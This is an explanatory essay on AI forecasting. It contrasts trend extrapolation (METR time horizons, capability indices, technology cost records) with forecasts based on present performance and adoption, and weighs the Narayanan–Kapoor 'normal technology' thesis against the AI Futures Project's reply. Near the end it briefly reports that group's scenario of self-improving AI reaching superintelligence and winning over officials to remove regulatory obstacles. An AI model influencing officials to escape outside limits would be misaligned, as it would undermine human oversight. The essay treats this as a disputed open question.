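# Forecasting AI from its trend or from its present state

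## The forecasting problem: level, slope and effects

AI forecasters try to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and how that will affect work, science, security and the economy. They have two kinds of evidence. The first is the present state of the technology, including what current systems get right, where they fail and how widely people use them. The second is the record of change, which has shown rapid improvement on most tests for several years. In 2026 the two support different forecasts, because systems with record test scores still fail at much ordinary work. Much of the disagreement about AI's future is about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves.

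In a case from November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's ratings had nevertheless risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two readers can accept all of these observations and still make opposite forecasts. One takes the failure as evidence that language models can write code to a specification but lack the judgement that research needs, while the other expects the failure to be temporary because the ratings are improving.

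### Level, slope and the date of catching up

A technology's level is how well it performs now on a stated measure, and its slope is how fast that level is changing. When the level grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, and the slope is easiest to state as the time the level takes to double, called the doubling time. If the level today is h₀ and the doubling time is d months, the level after t months is h₀ × 2^(t/d).

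Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

Suppose B trails A by a factor of g, A does not improve, and B's performance doubles every d months. B needs log₂(g) doublings to close the gap, so it catches up after d × log₂(g) months. For example, let A be a skilled person who can complete a project of 160 working hours, about a month, and let B be an AI system that can complete projects of 5 hours. The gap is a factor of 32, or five doublings. B catches up in 20 months if it doubles every four months, or in 35 months if it doubles every seven.

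| Gap (g) | d = 3 months | d = 4 months | d = 7 months | d = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| 32 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months | 60 months |
| 128 | 21 months | 28 months | 49 months | 84 months |

The wait grows in proportion to d but only with the logarithm of g. Misjudging B's present level by a factor of two shifts the predicted date by one doubling time, while misjudging the doubling time by a factor of two makes the predicted wait wrong by the same factor. This is why people who trust the trend don't care much about exactly how good today's systems are. But the arithmetic assumes that d stays constant for the entire wait, and the present level matters more when the gap is small. At g = 2, the wait is only one doubling time, so a factor-of-two error in the level is as large as the wait itself.

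### Scores, usefulness and effects

The formula gives the date when B reaches A on one measure. People often read more into that date and confuse forecasts of different things.

A forecast of a test score is about what a future model will achieve on a given set of tasks. A forecast of usefulness is about whether someone with a job to do will get acceptable work from the model, after counting the effort of instructing it and checking the result. A forecast of effect is about changes outside the test, such as in output, jobs, prices or harm. These effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, along with the changes in work that using it requires.

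A forecaster can predict AI's test scores correctly and still misjudge how useful it will be. By 2018 language models had passed human performance on a benchmark (a standard test) of reading comprehension, but they were useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. More recently, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability ranking.

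AI's effects also depend on how companies use it, not just on how useful it is. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* discusses a METR record of May 2026 and argues that a new high in what models can do unaided will not by itself persuade companies to hand work over. Effects can also grow while scores stay the same, if firms are still learning to use the models they already have.

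### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasting from a trend requires a long series of scores on one scale. Ordinary benchmarks do not provide this, because models soon score close to full marks and researchers write a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, written for METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person, so that trivial and very hard tasks could be placed on the same scale.

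METR's suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second, and the longest took 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a financial backtesting tool run 30 times faster. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead. The professionals had no background knowledge of the projects, so an hour on METR's scale is an hour of work for a capable newcomer.

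Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, σ is the logistic function, and h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is the point where β × (log h − log t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore h × e^(−1.39/β), so a flatter curve means a wider gap between the two horizons. Kwa and colleagues found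 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

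In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The doubling time at 80% success was 204 days. They were surer of the slope than of any single model's level, because if the suite contained tasks that are easy for AI given their length, every model's horizon would be too high, which would move the line up without changing its slope.

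A later check by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, partly supports them. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the timings could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be biased if stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

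### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives the main points of the series. The first three values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, for which the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) took rounded values from METR's chart. The next three, with 95% intervals, come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The 80% value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, for which Naam read it from the same METR chart.

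| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

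From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 180 in 35 months. That is seven and a half doublings, or one about every 4.7 months. The low and high ends of the Opus 4.6 interval give doubling times of 5.5 and 3.6 months. An elevenfold uncertainty about the level therefore leaves a fairly narrow range for the slope, at least over a period this long.

Over short periods the series is much less reliable. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two months apart, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. The intervals overlap so widely that neither change means much. David Rein of METR also warned about this noise in a post that Lee quotes.

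The doubling time also depends on the start date and the tasks in the suite. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old suite. For models since 2024, it was 89 days on the new suite. The five doublings in the worked example would take about 34 months at the first paper's 207-day rate, 22 months at 131 days and 15 months at 89.

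Equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. If this is right, most of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 was relatively easy to achieve. Other critics doubt that the measure tells us much about real work, and there is a separate dispute about whether the exponential will bend into an S-curve.

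METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its task suite. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model cannot do. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Once a model solves many of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to constrain the upper end of the curve, and the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6, 60.6 hours, is already twice the length of the longest task.

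Some observers took the Mythos result as a sign that AI had become too capable to measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the task suite had reached its limit only at 50% success, a low bar, and had plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He was right about 80%, since the four-hour horizon at that success rate is well within the range of the tasks. His point is weaker at 95%, because METR has too few tasks to measure horizons reliably at very high success rates.

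METR has since extended the suite and, in November, published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Models remained weaker on work that calls for judgement, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

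### Capability indices

A capability index puts models on one scale without timing any humans. The usual technique, item response theory, comes from the design of school and aptitude tests. It fits one ability number per model and one difficulty number per benchmark so that together they best reproduce the scores of many models on many benchmarks. An old, easy test and a new, hard one can share a scale as long as some models have taken both.

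The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall score hides some differences between domains, since Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an investigation inside the company, estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

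Index points have no natural unit, so "1.9 times as fast" is harder to interpret than it looks. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra unit is the same increase. Forecasters who want a unit convert points into hours. Naam notes that among the models METR had measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with about five more ECI points. By that rule, Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would mean a horizon about 1.7 times as long. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used the AECI in this way to estimate that the most capable models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That figure extrapolates beyond the range of METR's old suite, and Naam, who cites it, thinks it is far too high for real work.

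Forecasters use these measurements differently. Some extend the fitted trend line to estimate when it will reach a level that matters. Others start from what systems reliably do for people now, and expect that to change no faster than working practices have changed in the past. Still others examine what has driven the trend, chiefly computing power, data and research effort, and ask how long the supply of each can keep growing.

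## The case for forecasting from the trend

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued for forecasting from the trend in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared the public discussion of AI with the first weeks of Covid-19, when case numbers were doubling and anyone who extended the curve could see a pandemic coming, yet politicians and journalists treated it as a remote possibility. He thought people were repeating the mistake with AI. They notice that AI still makes errors when it writes programs and conclude that it will never do the job as well as a person, although a few years earlier a machine that could write programs at all was science fiction.

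Schrittwieser's main evidence was METR's time horizon. Because METR's tasks are mostly software, he added GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. He extended both trends and predicted that models would work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026 and match human experts in many industries by the end of that year. By METR's figures, the first prediction was correct at 50% success but not at 80%.

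*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* makes the same argument with the same example. It recalls news reports that it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. If a quantity is growing exponentially, the essay argues, then "even if it is modest currently, it's unlikely to stay that way". A reader who knows only the current number of cases can predict almost nothing about the later number. If 300 cases double every five days, there are about 1.2 million after two months.

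The comparison with Covid-19 is less helpful for predicting how long AI's growth will last. Epidemiologists knew why cases were multiplying and where the ceiling was, since a virus runs out of people to infect. *how to predict ai wrong* (2024) points out that outbreaks usually levelled off well short of that ceiling because people changed their behaviour. Every exponential flattens eventually, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants, but nobody knows where the ceiling is for AI.

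### New skills as well as better ones

Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues from recent progress that "AI will soon learn to do the things it's currently bad at". On this argument, a forecast that AI will get much better at coding and mathematics but stay poor at planning or physical work is bold rather than cautious, because it breaks with recent history. Most of the impressive abilities of current systems are in areas where AI was nearly useless five years earlier. In 2021 language models could not do arithmetic reliably, and they wrote code only in short snippets that a person had to check. By 2025 they could write code on their own, and by August 2026 they were settling old mathematical conjectures, though mostly by finding counterexamples rather than positive proofs.

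A common plan for a project of several years is to give AI the part it does well now and keep the rest for people. Philosophical Multicore expects such plans to go out of date, and gives the example of the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who learned special ways of wording requests to get more out of language models. Within a couple of years, the models understood plain requests and the skill had lost most of its value.

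The argument is a good reply to a fixed list of things that AI cannot do, but it is much weaker as a forecast of any particular skill. METR's horizon has a unit and a fitted slope, but nobody has a comparable series for the arrival of new skills, so we can't extend a trend to predict when a robot will be able to rewire a house. The examples are also all successes, and a fair count would include the skills that people expected by now and that AI still lacks. Philosophical Multicore concedes part of this and declines to predict which skills will come, or in what order.

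### How people misjudge exponential growth

*Empiricists vs extrapolators*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, attributes the repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". Psychologists have studied this weakness for fifty years. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974, and asked them to estimate its value for 1979. Each number is about 2.72 times the previous one, so the same growth would give roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants estimated less than half of that.

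Wagenaar and Han Timmers restated the model behind this result in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People do multiply, but by too small a factor. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it with a factor of α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and arrives at about 400 for 1979. Showing people more of the series did not help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when the series was inverted, so that the numbers fell instead of rising.

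These experiments count unbroken growth as the correct answer, but a participant who doubted that pollution could rise 150-fold in five years was arguably being sensible. The pandemic allowed a fairer test because researchers could ask about growth that had already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

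Other recent studies also found that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but placed noisy exponentials too low. Mathematical knowledge and a logarithmic axis both reduced the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants judged twenty graphs each. They underestimated most on ordinary axes late in an epidemic, and came close to the true values on logarithmic axes. Knowing about the bias helps little. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of the participants who estimated case numbers expected other people to guess too low, but they then guessed too low themselves. They did better when given doubling times instead of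 daily growth rates.

The bias has been replicated, and it probably explains some of the public surprise at each new generation of models. But it isn't evidence that AI's growth will continue. It is also a poor explanation for why some specialists reject trend forecasts, since they mostly work with logarithmic charts and doubling times, the two formats in which the error shrinks. Someone can read METR's trend line correctly and still doubt that it will continue for another three years.

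### Trend forecasts tested on 53 technologies

The history of other technologies is better evidence on whether trends continue. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each technology, they picked a past year and, using only the data up to then, calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years and extended it. They repeated this for every possible year, producing 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, and compared each one with what had happened.

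Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock. In the usual method of fitting a straight line, a bad year is a temporary departure and the next year starts again from the line. In a random walk the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks pile up. The variance of the forecast error is:

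variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term in the brackets comes from the new shocks, one for each year ahead. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and over τ years an error in the drift grows by a factor of τ, so its variance grows by a factor of τ². The second term is larger than the first once τ is greater than m, meaning the forecast covers more years than the record.

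Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their drift was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, and K was 0.15, with 33 yearly changes on record. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30. The bracket is 10 + 100/33 = 13.0, the variance is 0.0225 × 13.0 = 0.29, and the standard deviation is 0.54. Because y is a logarithm, two standard deviations mean a factor of e^1.08, or about 3, so the 95% range runs from $0.10 to $0.89. The table gives the corresponding factor for other distances, and for a forecaster with only five yearly changes on record.

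| Years ahead (τ) | 95% range, m = 33 | 95% range, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × or ÷ 1.4 | × or ÷ 1.4 |
| 5 | × or ÷ 2.1 | × or ÷ 2.6 |
| 10 | × or ÷ 3.0 | × or ÷ 5.2 |
| 17 | × or ÷ 4.6 | × or ÷ 13 |

A long price record adds little to a forecast of next year's price, but without one it is hardly possible to make even a rough forecast seventeen years ahead.

The errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to come in runs, with one unusually good year following another, and Farmer and Lafond had to add this to the model to make its error bars wide enough. For solar modules, the simple formula gives about a 1% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price, and the corrected formula gives 5%.

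Errors shrank as the forecasts drew on longer records, up to the 16 years that the data allowed, as one would expect if each technology kept roughly its own rate of improvement. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, though, there were signs, based on less data, that progress was slower than the trend predicted. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), used cumulative production instead of time to make the forecasts, on the theory that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. This improved the forecasts only slightly, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

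This evidence is about costs, so it applies to AI's abilities only by analogy. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable. DNA sequencing had the steepest drift in log cost, −0.84 a year, and also the largest shocks, with a K of 0.83. A time horizon that doubles every 207 days rises by 1.22 a year in natural logarithms, faster than any cost in their sample fell, so AI's trend may also be hard to predict.

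### Selection and absurd extrapolations

A sceptic can fairly object that these 53 technologies are the winners. Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly by availability, and people rarely keep decades of price records for a product that failed. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear power, whose cost rose. They made that cut using the full record, which no forecaster at the time could have done. Their results hold when they discard half of the technologies at random, but this doesn't remove the selection bias, because the remaining half comes from the same selected sample.

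The result still holds for technologies that kept improving, whose pace was steady enough to forecast with realistic error bars. The test cannot estimate the chance that a technology with a few good years behind it will keep improving. It did count sharp changes of pace within a series against the forecasts, but these changes were not common or large enough to make them unreliable.

Trends in production and use are less dependable than trends in cost. Farmer and Lafond warned that production is more likely than cost to drift away from an exponential. When they extended the growth of solar power in an appendix, they projected that it would reach 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, but it still supplies well under a tenth. Even so, *how to predict ai wrong* notes that a straight trend line would have predicted solar capacity better than the International Energy Agency did.

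Some extrapolations lead to predictions that nobody believes. In 2006, the year Gillette launched a razor with five blades, *The Economist* jokingly extended the trend to a razor with 14. An infant who kept growing at the same rate would be a giant within a few years.

We can say in advance why both fail. The razor series had only a handful of points, and it counted blades rather than measuring the closeness of the shave. Manufacturers had no reason to keep adding blades once customers stopped noticing the difference. With infants, we have seen growth level off in billions of earlier cases. A trend deserves more trust if it tracks something people want more of, if similar series have usually continued, and if the record is long compared with how far ahead we are forecasting. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that multiples also need a scale with a true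 zero. Dollars and working hours have one, but index points do not.

By these standards, METR's time horizon does fairly well for short-range forecasts and badly for long-range ones. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* observes that a quantity that doubles twice a year grows a million-fold in a decade. At that rate, the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would grow to about 6,000 years of full-time work for one person, and it's not clear that any tasks are that long. A ten-year forecast also covers a longer period than METR's data, which starts in 2019.

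But trend forecasters don't need to go that far. Over two years, a doubling time of seven months would turn 12 hours into about three weeks of full-time work, and a doubling time of four months would turn it into nearly five months.

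## The case for forecasting from present performance and use

A forecaster can accept that AI systems may soon complete tasks that take a person months and still expect the economy to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that it will transform the economy and society over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, as they did earlier general-purpose technologies, rather than something like a separate species.

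Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it is now and much of human work consists of supervising it. People often confuse their position with the weaker claims that AI is useless or that it will soon stop improving, both of which they deny. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they warned their new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so on their view neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their thesis.

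### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people and firms start to use the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

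| Stage | Example from software | Measure | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Experiments that compare work with and without the product | Unreliability, and the awkward last steps of making a product work |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
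| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Methods can improve very quickly when an AI system can practise without acting in the outside world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* recounts that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, surpassed every human chess player within three hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Engineers improved the cars through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and the driving produced data for better software. But each round required driving on real roads, and safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential work to resemble driving more than chess, partly because much of what an organisation's staff know is unwritten.

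They think adaptation is the slowest stage. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work. They benefited from electricity once they brought power to wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote Narayanan gave at a machine-learning conference in July. He thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun even in software engineering, one of the earliest fields to adopt it.

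An example with invented numbers shows why how fast capability improves matters so little to this forecast. Suppose new methods take two years, products another two, early adoption five and adaptation twenty, for a total of 29 years. If the methods arrive ten times as fast, the total only falls to 27.2 years. A forecaster who extends METR's time horizon is predicting only the end of the first stage. In practice the stages overlap, so the years don't add up this neatly, but the conclusion holds as long as adaptation takes about the same time however capable the AI is, which critics dispute.

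### What people learn by using AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that we can learn much from benchmarks about the second stage, products. Their best-known example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam that American lawyers must pass. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and language models are good at recalling what they have memorised. It hardly tests a lawyer's practical skills, which are much harder to mark by computer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in other fields too, the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles professional work. If they are right, benchmarks favour the work that suits AI best, and a model can score much higher without becoming much more useful.

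People who deploy a system find errors that its developers' tests missed. Epic, an American medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic's internal validation suggested that it was highly accurate. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It was a narrow predictor rather than a language model, so we can learn little from this case about how often today's systems fail. But it illustrates why a buyer would trust a trial in another hospital more than the developer's score.

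Software engineering is a better test, since AI now writes most of the code. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Narayanan why AI's effects should take decades. Narayanan answered that AI has not made software engineers obsolete because writing code is only about a third of their job. Another third is deciding what to build, and the rest is delivering it, which includes checking the code, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility if it fails. AI has reduced the time spent on writing code, which is the part coding benchmarks test, and the other two parts have expanded to fill the time. On these proportions, even a model that wrote perfect code instantly would let engineers do only one and a half times as much work until it could also help with the other parts.

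Observed use can make AI look better than its test scores as well as worse. In OpenAI's record of its own researchers' work, more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention, Fortune (2026) reports. With a little human attention, the agents completed many tasks that would have counted as failures in a test of unaided work.

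### Markets and companies' own records

The writer Richard Hanania considers AI a normal technology. He writes that he and others who share this view prefer market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or the end of the world listen to people in the industry. He was answering a critic who had extrapolated METR's time horizons and other measures of capability and concluded that very powerful AI was close.

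Markets are appealing as evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong, whereas someone who works at an AI company may gain from optimism about AI. Share prices and interest rates therefore reflect forecasts that people have backed with their savings. Employment and wage data instead show what has already happened.

The economic record in May 2026 favoured Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology", but only weakly, because those who predict explosive change mostly expect it after AI has automated AI research and would also expect fairly ordinary statistics before then. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Thompson judged that the "normal technology" account seemed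 to fit much of the evidence.

Prices can also be interpreted in more than one way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid change, proposes measuring how much AI matters by what users are willing to pay for it, and observes that this is growing unusually fast. Share prices reflect expected profits, which can stay low even for a very useful technology if competition pushes down what companies can charge. Forecasts can be checked against market indicators, but someone has to specify which price should move, and by how much, if AI is about to transform the economy.

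Hanania also cites an article by the technology writer Ramez Naam as a sign that graphs of AI capability can mislead. Forecasters can also check such graphs against how AI companies use their own models. Their staff get the newest models first and know how to use them, and few regulations limit that use. If AI changed little at these companies, it would be hard to believe it was about to change hospitals.

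Usage at OpenAI is rising quickly, however. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, describes a company chart of daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the jump began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a more capable model changed working habits within weeks. But the chart does not measure how much more research people completed, and a more expensive model would raise spending even if usage stayed the same.

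Looking only at the level of use can repeat the mistake of early commentators on Covid-19. In August 2024, generative AI accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours in the United States. If that share doubled every year, it would pass half of all hours within four years. Nothing guarantees such growth, but a low share is not evidence against it. Forecasting from present performance and use is more persuasive when it is based on how use and its results are changing than on how small they still are.

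Company records need outside checks too. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention, and that it had released neither the code nor the logs.

### The reply: AI is not a tool like the others

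The main reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The group accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of generalising from the AI of the 2010s, such as sepsis predictors and tools that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay for integration and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything looks wrong. The group argues that because language models are general and in some ways resemble people, a lawyer can use one much as he would a paralegal, often without asking anyone's permission.

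This means that more capable AI shortens the adaptation stage itself. Electricity could not redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system might reorganise an office, or fit into the existing one as a new employee does. Mounk raised a related possibility with Narayanan, that new companies could build themselves around AI from the start, which would make the slowness of old ones matter less. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics. He stresses that somebody has to be accountable for the work, which has so far kept people involved.

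The AI Futures Project also thinks the pace of change depends more on bold adopters than on cautious ones. It focuses on governments, armed forces and above all AI laboratories, which face little regulation and are skilled at using their own products. It expects that within two to ten years of its 2025 essay, AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that leads to superintelligence. The laboratories could then use superintelligence to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

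It responds to the example of self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades may reflect how poorly software learned from limited experience. This is a fair objection to treating twenty years as a natural limit, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because a teenager starts lessons with sixteen years' experience of the physical world and other people, and nobody knows how soon AI will learn as efficiently.

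### How far the answer rests on evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor use data to dispute the claim that people are adopting AI rapidly. They write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that access to a capability is weak evidence of how often people use it or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap is so wide that the two surveys probably defined use differently or sampled different groups of doctors.

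Later use of thinking models also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They report that use rose dramatically after GPT-5 introduced an automatic switch that chose a thinking model when a question needed one. The obstacle was real, but this change to the product removed much of it without any institution having to adapt.

Their answer on self-improvement has much less evidence behind it. They argue that the main limits on AI's power are outside the system, such as regulation and the need to experiment on people, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. But the AI Futures Project claims that a vastly more capable system could act on those outside limits, for example by winning over officials. Whether it could is an open factual question, and classifying the limits as external does not answer it.

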